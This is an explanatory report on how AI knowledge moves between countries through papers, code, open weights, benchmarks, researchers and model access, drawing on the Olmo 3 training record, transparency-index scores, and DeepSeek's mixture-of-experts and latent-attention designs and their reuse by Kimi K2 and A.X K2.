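# How published AI research and open-source projects carry methods across national borders

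## What can be shared about an AI system

Knowledge of how to build artificial intelligence (AI) moves between countries when researchers publish papers and code, companies put finished models online for anyone to download, engineers change jobs, and customers in one country use models that run in another. Most of this is ordinary science and trade. It became a question of state policy in October 2022, when the United States government restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training AI models and of chipmaking equipment.

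Chinese laboratories then had to catch up under those restrictions, and published material helped them. According to *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, many began by building on Llama, a model the American company Meta had released for download. A little more than two years after ChatGPT's release, the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model, and the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in American stock-market history. The chip controls did not apply to Llama, which reached China as a file. How much else of the frontier (the most capable models at a given date, and the methods used to make them) can spread that way depends on what a developer has to share. This is easiest to see by following how one model is made.

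### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), picks one, appends it and repeats. The computation needs an architecture, which specifies the network's operations, their order and their size. It also needs weights, the numbers used in those operations. An engineer can write an architecture in a few hundred lines of code. The weights start as billions of random numbers, and training adjusts them to useful values.

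Few developers let outsiders follow the whole training process, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step for a model with 32 billion weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processed about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific documents and other text. At each position it predicted the next token, and the training program adjusted the weights slightly to lower −log p, where p is the probability the model had given to the token that came next. A model learns its grammar, its facts and much of its programming skill in this stage. Ai2 then trained the model on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering text ("midtraining"), followed by another 100 billion to prepare it for long documents.

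At this stage the model is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training makes it better at following them. Ettinger and colleagues first trained the model on examples of good answers, many with the reasoning written out. They then used pairs of answers, making the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

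Developers evaluate their work throughout this process with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They use benchmarks to choose between training recipes long before they have a finished model. The Ai2 team tested its data choices on small models, which do no better than chance on some tasks, so it had to group related tasks and find finer measures on which small models differ.

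The run took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, with roughly 47 days for pretraining and its extensions and nine for post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $2.75 million. Ettinger and colleagues add that this time was largely spent applying their best recipe. It doesn't include the research that a team without the recipe would have to do.

Every stage leaves behind material that a developer can publish or keep. Ai2 published all of the following for Olmo 3.

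| Stage | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|
| Architecture | A description in the paper; code that defines the network |
| Pretraining | A pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, and the selection that the model saw; code for cleaning and training; logs; copies of the weights saved along the way ("checkpoints") |
| Midtraining and long documents | Two further pools of text, of 2 trillion and 640 billion tokens; more checkpoints |
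| Post-training | Example answers, answer pairs and practice problems; training code; the final weights |
| Evaluation | The benchmark suite; scoring code; a program for keeping test questions out of the training data |

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service. Claude Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic, is a current example. Customers send text over the internet to a model running on computers the provider controls, and they receive text back. Its output costs $50 per million tokens, according to the news tracker AIAIAI.FYI, in *Open source*. This has become the most common arrangement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on a list of notable models that the research group Epoch AI selects by hand. Of the 95 models from 2025, developers offered 45 through an interface of this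 kind and released 80 without training code.

Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. The Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.3, on 4 September 2026, and Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of such models, soon showed about 410,000 downloads. Anyone with the file can run the model where the developer can't observe it, study its internal workings and train it further. The file comes with a licence, which limits its lawful use without removing anything from the file. Z.ai wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3, while many developers use Apache 2.0, which permits nearly everything.

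A developer can release a model's final weights without releasing those from earlier stages of training. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, for example, has no published base model. Outsiders can use the finished model and train it further, but they cannot repeat Alibaba's post-training from its starting point.

Fully open models, such as Olmo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus, come with weights, training data, training code and a full account of the training procedure. Instella-MoE, a model with 16 billion weights, joined them in September 2026. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists checkpoints from every major stage, data mixtures, training settings, code and evaluation protocols. Ai2 has since released five smaller models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. *Introducing Olmicro* presents them as a way to use modest computers to study how models learn.

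A fully open model can be competitive for its size. In the Ai2 team's own tests, an updated Olmo 3 scored 78.1 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 70.9 for Qwen 3 32B. It scored lower on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with 57.5 compared with Qwen's 67.3. Both models are much smaller than the largest open-weight models, and neither is at the frontier.

Published training data also let researchers check whether test questions slipped into the training text, which is hard to rule out from the weights alone. If they did, a model may score well from memory. Ettinger and colleagues cite reinforcement learning experiments in which such leaks made a meaningless reward work as well as a correct one.

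"Open source" is a looser term. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* uses it for models released with training code and data as well as weights. In the same article, Jason Warner, whose company Poolside makes open-weight models, speaks of demand for American "open-source" AI. A claim that an "open-source" release shared a method may therefore be wrong, since the release may have contained only the trained weights.

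### The six channels

A channel is one route by which AI knowledge moves. There are six of them, and each has its own gaps.

| Channel | What it can carry | What it cannot carry |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Ideas, designs, formulas, settings, reported results | The working model; whatever the authors left out |
| Code | An exact version of a method that a computer can run | The trained weights; the reasons behind most choices |
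| Weights | The abilities of one finished model | The recipe for making the next one |
| Benchmarks | A definition of success and a way to measure it | A method for succeeding |
| People | Know-how: practical knowledge that written accounts leave out | The computers and large data sets of the old employer |
| Access to a closed model | Answers, and proof that something is possible | The weights, the training code and the data |

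If a laboratory publishes a paper on a better way to train models on mathematical problems, a reader abroad can learn the method but still needs a base model, a set of problems and engineers to apply it. If the laboratory also releases the weights, the same reader can have the trained model within hours, but may still be unable to build the next version.

Neither release includes the substantial hardware needed to use it. Inkling, an open-weight model from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, has 975 billion weights, which fill 1.95 terabytes at two bytes each. Running the model at that precision takes more than two terabytes of memory on specialised chips, or about sixteen of Nvidia's H200s, according to a Register article reproduced by SoylentNews (2026). A compressed version needs half as many chips. Users can download the model for free but still have to pay for the hardware to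 run it, and training a model of that size from scratch would take far more hardware.

Know-how is harder to count than chips or files. A paper usually records the runs that worked, while the people who did the work also remember which runs failed and what the first signs of trouble were. They can pass this knowledge on by moving to another country or by holding posts in two countries. For example, Michael Noukhovitch, a core contributor to Olmo 3, lists affiliations with Ai2 in Seattle and with Mila and the Université de Montréal in Canada. According to Stanford HAI, 89% fewer AI researchers and developers now move to the United States than in 2017.

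Access to a closed model seems to share the least, since customers receive only answers, but those answers can be used to train another model, which researchers call distillation. Access is also the easiest to withdraw, because a company such as Anthropic can end a customer's account at any time. If Z.ai deleted GLM-5.3 from its download page, everyone who had already downloaded the model would still have it.

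### How papers and code circulate

AI researchers commonly post their work first as a preprint, a paper put online before peer review or without it. The main preprint server is arXiv, which dates from 1991 and is free to read. According to Physics Today, it holds nearly three million preprints and gets tens of millions of downloads a month. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is on topic and in proper scholarly form, but they do not peer-review it.

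A method can be available worldwide on the day it is posted. Under the server's schedule, *Availability of submissions*, a paper submitted by 14:00 US Eastern time from Monday to Thursday normally goes public at 20:00 the same day. That is eight or nine o'clock the next morning in Beijing and Singapore, depending on the season, so a student there can read the paper at the start of the working day, at the same time as the authors' rivals in California. The *Submission Guidelines* also require authors to grant an irrevocable licence to distribute the work.

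Peer review mostly happens after a preprint is posted, at journals and large annual conferences. Conferences take months to select papers, and by then specialists have often read the preprints. Conferences add a check on quality and a chance to question the authors. The largest, NeurIPS, had about 26,000 participants in 2025, including those who attended online. For 2024, Stanford HAI counted about 62,500 AI publications in preprint repositories and 62,000 at conferences. The split is approximate because databases can be slow to record that a preprint has since been formally published.

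Companies often publish a technical report on a model instead of a conference paper. The developer writes the report and decides how much to disclose, and the report usually isn't peer reviewed. The technical reports on Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE are unusually detailed. Others give benchmark scores but little about how the developer achieved them.

Developers share code and model weights on separate sites. Code goes on GitHub, where Stanford HAI counted 5.6 million AI projects in 2025. Only about 207,000 of those had ten or more "stars", which users give to projects that interest them, so most are personal experiments. Hugging Face hosts models and data sets, including more than three million public models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the company's own report. Links connect the sites. The first page of the Olmo 3 paper links to the weights, data sets, training code and logs, so a reader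 with enough chips could start working with them the same day.

The server received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, according to Boboris (2026). Her article, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, attributes part of the growth to AI writing and research tools. Submissions in the AI category grew more than sixfold over those two years, according to *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, which also mentions that good papers are delayed by days to weeks behind poor ones. Since 1 October, each author may submit only two new papers a month. Since January, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field (Jones, 2026), and every paper now needs an English version. These rules probably burden newcomers most in places with few established authors. They do little to slow papers from well-known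 laboratories, which are the kind that carry frontier methods. Readers may now have more trouble finding time to search thousands of papers for a useful one than getting access to the papers.

### Why the evidence is mostly American and Chinese

The United States and China make most of the notable AI models. Stanford HAI counted 50 from the United States and 30 from China in 2025, followed by five from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. The exact numbers call for some caution because they depend on Epoch AI's judgment of what is notable, but no plausible change of criteria would close the gap between the top two countries and the rest. Highly cited research follows a similar pattern. Of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, 46 had an author at an American institution and 41 had an author at a Chinese one, with joint papers counted for both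 countries.

Places outside the United States and China matter more than model counts alone would show. Europe has 24% of the GitHub AI projects with at least ten stars, compared with 32% for the United States. It has also produced the fully open Apertus model and the French company Mistral, which releases open-weight models. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per person. Canada contributes largely through people and institutes such as Mila. A method can pass through any of these places on its way between the United States and China.

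Many researchers in China share code on the domestic sites Gitee and GitCode, which Stanford HAI's data do not cover. China's 11% share of the same GitHub projects therefore probably understates how much its programmers publish.

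## Which knowledge is published and which is kept secret

Developers decide separately what to publish about each part of a model. The fullest record of their decisions is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have compiled since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they had disclosed about their flagship models. Of these questions, 34 concern data, computing power and other inputs, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use afterwards. Two members of the team scored every answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then object or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

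The index covers the flagship models of May 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of them. It is still useful because the team judged American and Chinese companies by the same criteria. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 are closed, while the Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, are open-weight. The index leaves out non-profit developers, so the last column below relies on Ai2's own documents about Olmo 3.

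### What developers disclose, layer by layer

| Layer | Closed American models (o3, Claude 4) | Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3) | Fully open model (Olmo 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Not published, including the number of weights | Published in detail | Published, with code |
| Optimiser and settings | Not published | Partly published | Published, with training logs |
| Data mixture | A few facts about how the company collected data | Total size, and a few facts about collection | The data itself |
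| Reinforcement-learning tasks and graders | Not published | Method described; full problem sets not published | Problems and training code |
| Training software | Not published | Some components | Complete code |
| Evaluation results | Scores, without everything needed to repeat the tests | Scores, without everything needed to repeat the tests | Scores, test suite and scoring code |
| Total cost | Not published | No total; DeepSeek gives hardware and training time | Chip-hours and an estimated price for the main run |

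Disclosure of architecture differs most between open-weight and closed models. All five companies in the index with open-weight flagships described their architectures in detail, and none of the eight with closed flagships did. Releasing weights makes this disclosure almost unavoidable, because nobody can run them without code that specifies the network. The developer can still keep every other layer in the table secret.

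The optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Its settings include how large each change is and how much text the program processes before making one. Outsiders can learn very little about these choices from the finished weights, so they depend on the developer's account. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists many of the settings for the base model from which DeepSeek made R1. Ai2 also publishes its training logs, so readers can see how the settings worked during training.

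Companies say least about data. Eight of the 13 disclosed nothing about its size, its mix of languages and subjects, or how an outsider could obtain or replicate it. Of these details, DeepSeek and Alibaba gave only the size. A competitor can learn from the size how much text to gather, but not which text to choose or in what proportions. Only IBM named the sources it had licensed, although the press has reported many deals between AI companies and publishers.

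For reinforcement learning, a developer needs problems and a grader, which is a program or a second model that scores each attempt. The index doesn't ask about either separately, a serious gap now that so much of a model's skill comes from this stage. Ai2 published its problems for Olmo 3, which Ettinger and colleagues extended beyond mathematics and programming, the fields where answers are easiest to check. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which measures the resources behind Olmo 3, the team discarded problems that the model already solved too often, because it had little to learn from them. DeepSeek described its method and scoring rules for R1, but an outsider has to assemble a comparable set of problems.

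Whether a team can use thousands of chips efficiently depends on its training software. Of the 13 companies, only IBM released code that outsiders could use to train its model. DeepSeek has released components, such as a library for moving data between chips, but not the whole system. In October 2026, Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, a complete training system for large "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most of the largest open-weight models have this design, and the engineering behind it had been hard to learn from earlier Olmo code.

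Benchmark scores were the only information that nearly all the companies (12 of 13) published. Wan and colleagues point out that good scores help to sell a model. Only IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests, and no company reported how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed more than DeepSeek and Alibaba about their models' risks and the measures against them. These disclosures matter for public oversight but contain little that would help someone build a model.

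Published cost figures are hard to compare because they cover different amounts of work. IBM put the total cost of Granite 3, a model with eight billion weights, at $10 million. It spent $4 million on preparing data, $2 million on searching for good settings, $2 million on the final pretraining run and $2 million on post-training and related experiments. DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of about $5.6 million covers the final training of V3 and, according to its technical report, leaves out earlier research and experiments.

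The main cost estimate for Olmo 3, $2.75 million, corresponds to about 1.4 million hours on H100 chips and leaves out much of the work of preparing data. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that the team also used about 4.9 million chip-hours on the Frontier supercomputer to generate artificial training data and filter problems. Frontier has older AMD chips that do less work per hour, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the data work was clearly a large part of the project. By contrast, the later improvement to Olmo 3.1 took 21 more days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips, according to the news site Data Phoenix, which comes to about 113,000 chip-hours. It raised scores by more than five points on AIME mathematics problems and more than 20 on a test of following instructions.

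### Open weights do not make a developer transparent

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) calls a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices, whether or not it releases its models' weights. IBM does both, and scored 95 out of 100 on Stanford's transparency index, the highest score in the index's history. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, both below the average of 41. Meta scored 31 for Llama 4, whose weights were also available for download.

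These totals are a poor guide to how much a company shares about its methods. Anthropic scored 46, well above DeepSeek, largely because it disclosed more about risks, monitoring and rules for users. A competitor abroad would care more about the 30 questions on data collection, data properties, computing power and basic facts about the model. Based on the percentages Wan and colleagues give for each company, DeepSeek met ten of these, Alibaba seven, Anthropic four and OpenAI one. The Chinese companies were secretive compared with IBM, but they disclosed more than the leading closed developers about the material that helps others build models.

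The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the test was harder. The team wrote 55 new questions, kept only nine unchanged and raised the standard for several others. Fewer companies also took part, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to prepare a report, down from 74%. This lower participation matters because companies disclosed previously unpublished information in their 2024 reports, on an average of about 17 questions each.

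Some companies also disclosed less than they had before. AI21 Labs disclosed the training compute and energy use of its flagship model in 2024 but withheld both in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and that of the French company Mistral fell from 55 to 18. These drops are too large to be explained by new questions alone, since Amazon lost only two points and Anthropic five. IBM and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, raised their scores on the same harder test.

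### How much AI start-ups publish

Research papers are another measure of what companies share. In July 2026, Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted a preprint on 317 AI start-ups valued at more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for studying unreliable research, had earlier criticised the blood-testing company Theranos for making claims without published evidence. The team counted a paper only if a company researcher was its first or last author, since those positions usually indicate a leading role.

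Grasso (2026) reports in *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche* that researchers found 2,077 publications by AI unicorns, 1,389 of them peer-reviewed and 688 preprints. According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, 166 of the companies, or 52%, had published none. Sixteen companies produced 60% of the papers, about 78 each, while the other 135 that published averaged about six. In 2025, the group led 950 of the world's 919,486 AI papers. The researchers found no relationship between a company's valuation and the number of papers it published.

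Citations were even more concentrated, with the same 16 companies receiving 92% of them. OpenAI received 39% and the Chinese company Megvii 27%. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. These companies' small share of all papers understates their effect on the field, because a few of their papers have had very many readers.

According to Grasso, the Chinese start-ups publish more consistently than the American ones, which fits the pattern in the transparency index. But Megvii makes facial-recognition software, so its 53 highly cited papers are probably weak evidence of whether Chinese companies now share their methods for training language models.

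The study also leaves out much of what companies release. Google, Meta and Alibaba are too old and too large to count as start-ups, so it excludes Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It also excludes papers in which company researchers had only a supporting role, and the blog posts, code and data that many companies now release outside academic channels. Grasso mentions that people at Hugging Face call this habit the "blogification" of research. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI is in the sample, but its release of the weights of Kimi K3 would add nothing to its total. The preprint, which had not passed peer review when the two news reports appeared, is best read as a study of start-ups' part in academic publishing rather than a measure of how much useful knowledge they gave away.

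### The retreat from openness

OpenAI once published most of what a specialist would want to know about its language models. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of weights, the dimensions of the network and the mixture of training text. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company withheld all three, along with the hardware, the training compute and the training method, citing competition and safety. The report still included many pages of exam and benchmark results. Technical reports on closed models since then have largely done the same, publishing test results but few details of how the models were built.

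Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then became more cautious about publishing research. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing current and former staff, that the laboratory was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had made approval to publish harder to get. Such an embargo hinders rivals less than an omission like OpenAI's, because a method published six months late may still be worth copying, while outsiders have to rediscover one that is never published. The embargo also makes published papers a less reliable guide to the frontier, because readers see what the laboratory knew six months earlier.

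Google was also late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, which led British lawmakers to ask whether it had kept its public commitments. Meta changed course more sharply. In July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay that open models were the way forward for the industry. In 2025, the company released the weights of Llama 4 but no technical report, as Stanford HAI observes. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

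Alibaba became more selective about which models it released with open weights. It released many models in the Qwen 3 family, but in September 2025 it offered the largest, Qwen3-Max, only through its own service. This lets a company attract users with free models while charging for the strongest. A statement that a company or country "open-sources its AI" may therefore be true of every model except the best one.

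By 2026, the frontier companies had become more secretive, but the best public account of how to train a large model had become more complete. Fully open developers were trying to show that larger models could also be released with a complete account of how they were made. In September, the Abu Dhabi research institute IFM released six fully open models, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. The largest has 375 billion weights, more than eleven times as many as the largest Olmo 3 model.

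### Why companies publish, and why they stop

One reason companies give models away is to get more people to use them. In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg explained that Meta, unlike OpenAI, did not make its money by selling access to models, so releasing Llama did little harm to its revenue. If many developers built on Llama, Meta would also be less likely to end up dependent on a competitor's system. Alibaba has a similar interest in making Qwen easy to use. Wan and colleagues note that it published worked examples for connecting Qwen to other software, under a licence that permits nearly any use. Companies that want more users have good reason to publish weights and instructions, but much less reason to publish the mix of data they trained on, which few customers need and competitors would want.

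Outsiders can also improve what a company releases. Zuckerberg said that after Meta published its designs for servers and data centres, suppliers adopted them as a standard and Meta's costs fell. Similarly, Ettinger and colleagues at Ai2 combined their own changes to reinforcement learning with methods from other open projects, then published the result for those projects to use.

Publishing helps companies recruit because researchers build their careers on papers. A former DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish could ruin a scientist's career. Among the start-up authors that Ioannidis and his colleagues identified, 38% also held posts at universities or research institutes, where publications matter for promotion. A company that forbids papers has to offer higher pay, better computers or more interesting problems instead. The richest laboratories can offer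 all of these, which may be why they have been able to restrict publication without losing most of their staff.

Public money supports the most complete releases. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million for open AI infrastructure, and Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) argues that researchers without weights, data and methods are "left studying a black box". Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since people who train and run open models need chips. The IFM release is part of the United Arab Emirates' effort to become a global centre for AI. None of these backers needs to sell access to the models to recover its money.

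Companies that sell access to their models have more to lose by publishing. A drug company can publish a discovery and protect it with a patent, but Grasso points out that this has not worked well in AI. Google patented parts of the transformer, but the rest of the industry used the architecture without paying. Secrecy is often the only protection for a method that a company found through expensive experiments. Peer review is also too slow for a start-up that expects to replace its model within the year.

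Legal risk gives companies another reason to keep quiet, especially about their training data. Several developers are defending copyright suits, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one brought by authors. A detailed list of training sources could give future plaintiffs evidence. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting a model's dangers may also create liability, which could explain why companies publish less about risks than about abilities.

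Wan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that company choice explains more than these common pressures, because IBM faces the same courts and competitors and satisfactorily answered all 34 of the index's questions about inputs. IBM shows that disclosure is possible, but it is weak evidence about frontier developers. Granite 3 cost $10 million and was not competing to be the world's most capable model, so its recipe was worth less to rivals. IBM also sells to businesses, and such companies in the index disclosed about five times as much about inputs as the others. Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclosed the least about training compute for the models thought to have used the most. The choice to publish seems to depend heavily on how much a competitor would gain.

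Regulation is unlikely to change what companies keep secret any time soon. California and the European Union now require developers to disclose information about the risks of frontier models, but a company can comply fully without revealing its optimiser settings, data mixture or practice problems.

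## How model architectures spread between countries

A language model's architecture takes less space to write down than any other part of the model. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes the structure of DeepSeek-V3 with twelve numbers, including the number of layers (61), the vocabulary size (129,280 tokens) and the width (7,168), which is how many numbers represent each token between layers. Developers keep such values in a short configuration file. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines the model's two most distinctive parts in only sixteen equations. An engineer in any country can program the same network from the equations and the file.

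A company that releases a model's weights also discloses the model's architecture. Even without the accompanying code, the weight file would reveal much of it, because the file holds labelled tables whose dimensions match the network's. For example, a table of 512 by 7,168 shows that the network compresses 7,168 numbers into 512.

A team that copies an architecture gets none of the original model's learned knowledge, so it still needs data, chips and a training recipe. Copying mainly saves the team from testing designs that turn out to be worse.

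### From the transformer to Llama

Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017. Each of its layers has an attention step, which gathers information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. For attention, the network computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query q with the key k of each earlier token by multiplying the two lists pairwise and adding up the results. It then turns these scores into proportions that sum to one, and uses them to average the values v:

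output = Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(q · kⱼ / √d) vⱼ

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into proportions. A layer has many "heads" that do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values.

The attention formula ignores word order, so a transformer needs a separate way to represent it. In 2021, Jianlin Su and colleagues in China published rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the network compares two tokens, their positions affect the score only through the difference between their angles, which depends on how far apart the tokens are.

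Meta's Llama, the best-known American open-weight design, used rotary encoding, a Chinese method, from its first version in 2023. It also used SwiGLU, a feed-forward design that a Google researcher had published in 2020. DeepSeek's first general language models, with 7 and 67 billion weights, followed in January 2024. *From Llama-2 Replication to DeepSeek V3.2&R1*, a review of the company's papers, describes their architecture as similar to Llama's. DeepSeek adopted the design but trained its own weights, unlike the developers who started from Meta's weights.

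In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) traced 26 innovations used in the ten largest publicly documented language models, measured by training compute. They credited most of the innovations to American companies: 14 to Google, five to OpenAI and three to Meta. The ten models used Google's innovations 55 times in total, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times. Three of the models came from the Chinese companies Baidu, Huawei and Inspur, so some of these methods spread from the United States to China.

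The totals don't measure that flow directly, because they also include companies' use of their own inventions. Cottier and colleagues left out methods with purely academic origins and had to exclude GPT-4 because OpenAI had published too little about it. They advise particular caution with these results. The study stopped at June 2023, before DeepSeek published the two designs that other developers have since copied most visibly.

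### Mixture of experts in DeepSeek-V3

One of those designs is DeepSeekMoE, a version of mixture of experts that DeepSeek introduced in January 2024. Google researchers had applied mixture of experts to large language networks in 2017 and developed it further in a system called GShard. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Other developers typically had 8 to 16 experts per layer when DeepSeekMoE appeared. DeepSeek used 64 smaller ones and added shared experts that process every token. The shared experts were meant to learn knowledge common to all text so that the others could specialise.

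DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 256 selectable experts and one shared expert in each of 58 layers. Its first three layers have ordinary feed-forward networks. In the other layers, a token goes through these steps:

1. The layer receives the 7,168 numbers that represent the token.
2. A small component called the router scores all 256 selectable experts. Each expert has its own list of 7,168 learned numbers, which the router multiplies pairwise with the token's and adds up. It converts the result to a score between 0 and 1.
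3. The router adds a small correction to each score and picks the eight experts with the highest totals.
4. It divides the eight uncorrected scores by their sum, giving proportions that add up to one.
5. The eight experts and the shared expert process the token. The layer multiplies each selected expert's output by its proportion, adds the shared expert's output, and adds everything to the original 7,168 numbers.

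The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token. Each expert has about 44 million weights, stored in three tables of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, and all the experts together have about 656 billion. For each token, the model runs nine experts in each of the 58 layers, using about 23 billion weights. Attention and the remaining parts account for most of the other 14 billion.

The amount of calculation per token depends mainly on how many weights the model uses. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, about eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3 uses. DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design doesn't save memory in the same way, because the next token may need different experts and all 671 billion weights have to be ready.

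The corrections in step 3 keep the router from sending most tokens to a few popular experts, which would leave the chips holding the others idle. Earlier designs added a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty made the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusts the corrections after each training step, lowering them by 0.001 for experts that received too many tokens and raising them by the same amount for experts that received too few.

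DeepSeek tested this by training two versions of a model with about 229 billion weights, one with the corrections and one without. With the corrections, the score rose from 70.7 to 74.5 on school mathematics problems and from 40.2 to 46.3 on a programming test, but fell slightly, from 68.3 to 67.2, on a broad test of knowledge. The report therefore gives a competitor some reason to trust the method, whereas the configuration file would show only that DeepSeek had chosen it.

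### How latent attention saves memory

DeepSeek's other influential design is multi-head latent attention (MLA), which it introduced with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. A model writing an answer needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. It stores them in a cache, since computing them again for every new token would be wasteful. In ordinary attention with 128 heads and 128 numbers per key or value, each token adds this much to the cache in every layer:

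2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers

With MLA, the network compresses the token's 7,168 numbers to 512 and stores those. It can recover the keys and values for all 128 heads by multiplying this short list by learned tables. *LIMINAL* (2025) explains that the network can avoid this step by combining the tables that expand keys and values with the neighbouring ones for queries and outputs. If q is the query, c the compressed list and W the table that expands c into a key, then q · (Wc) equals (Wᵀq) · c. The network can therefore transform the query once and compare it directly with the compressed lists.

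Rotary encoding would break this shortcut because the rotation differs for each position and can't become part of a fixed table. DeepSeek therefore stores a separate 64-number rotary key that all heads share. The total is 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token per layer, about 57 times fewer than 32,768.

The memory savings from multi-head latent attention (MLA) matter most for long texts. At two bytes per number, a 61-layer model with ordinary attention would need about 512 gigabytes to cache 128,000 tokens, more than six Nvidia H800 chips can hold. MLA needs about nine gigabytes, which leaves room on the same chips for many more users.

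However, few developers of large models were still using ordinary attention. Llama 2 already used grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key and one value. With eight groups and 128 numbers in each key and value, this stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers. MLA's saving then falls from 57 times to about 3.6 times, which is still large for a company paying for the chips.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) shrinks the key-value cache, which holds data about earlier tokens. Memory limits how many answers a chip can work on at once, and reading the cache takes time for every token, so a smaller cache lets the same chips serve more customers or produce more attempts for reinforcement learning. This is especially useful to a company that can't buy enough chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a less capable chip that Nvidia sold in China because of US export restrictions.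 Chip scarcity probably gave DeepSeek more reason to develop MLA, but a developer with plenty of chips also benefits from lower costs.

### Who has reused DeepSeek's design

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, is the best-documented case. The technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes the architecture as similar to DeepSeek-V3's and compares the two models' settings. Shaowei Liu, a Moonshot engineer, explained the choice on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. Before training K2, the company tested many alternatives in small experiments, and the best only matched DeepSeek-V3's design. Moonshot was already taking risks with a new optimiser and a larger model, so it kept the architecture and changed four settings.

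Moonshot based two of the changes on experiments. It found that raising the total number of experts, while still using eight per token, kept lowering the model's error. It chose 384 experts and, to offset the extra computing resources they required, cut the attention heads from 128 to 64. With 128 heads, K2 would have needed 83% more computation to process a text of 128,000 tokens, while in Moonshot's tests doubling the heads reduced the error by only 0.5% to 1.2%. Moonshot also kept an ordinary feed-forward network in only the first layer and let the router choose freely among all the experts. The chip-industry research company SemiAnalysis reports that the later Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7-Code share one architecture, also in DeepSeek's style.

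A South Korean model is closer still to DeepSeek-V3 in its dimensions. SK Telecom published the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) in August 2026.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | A.X K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released from | China | China | South Korea |
| Total weights | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion | 688 billion |
| Weights used per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion | 33 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 61 |
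| Width | 7,168 | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Attention | MLA | MLA | MLA |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 | 64 |
| Selectable experts, and number used | 256, 8 | 384, 8 | 256, 8 |
| Shared experts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Width of each expert | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |

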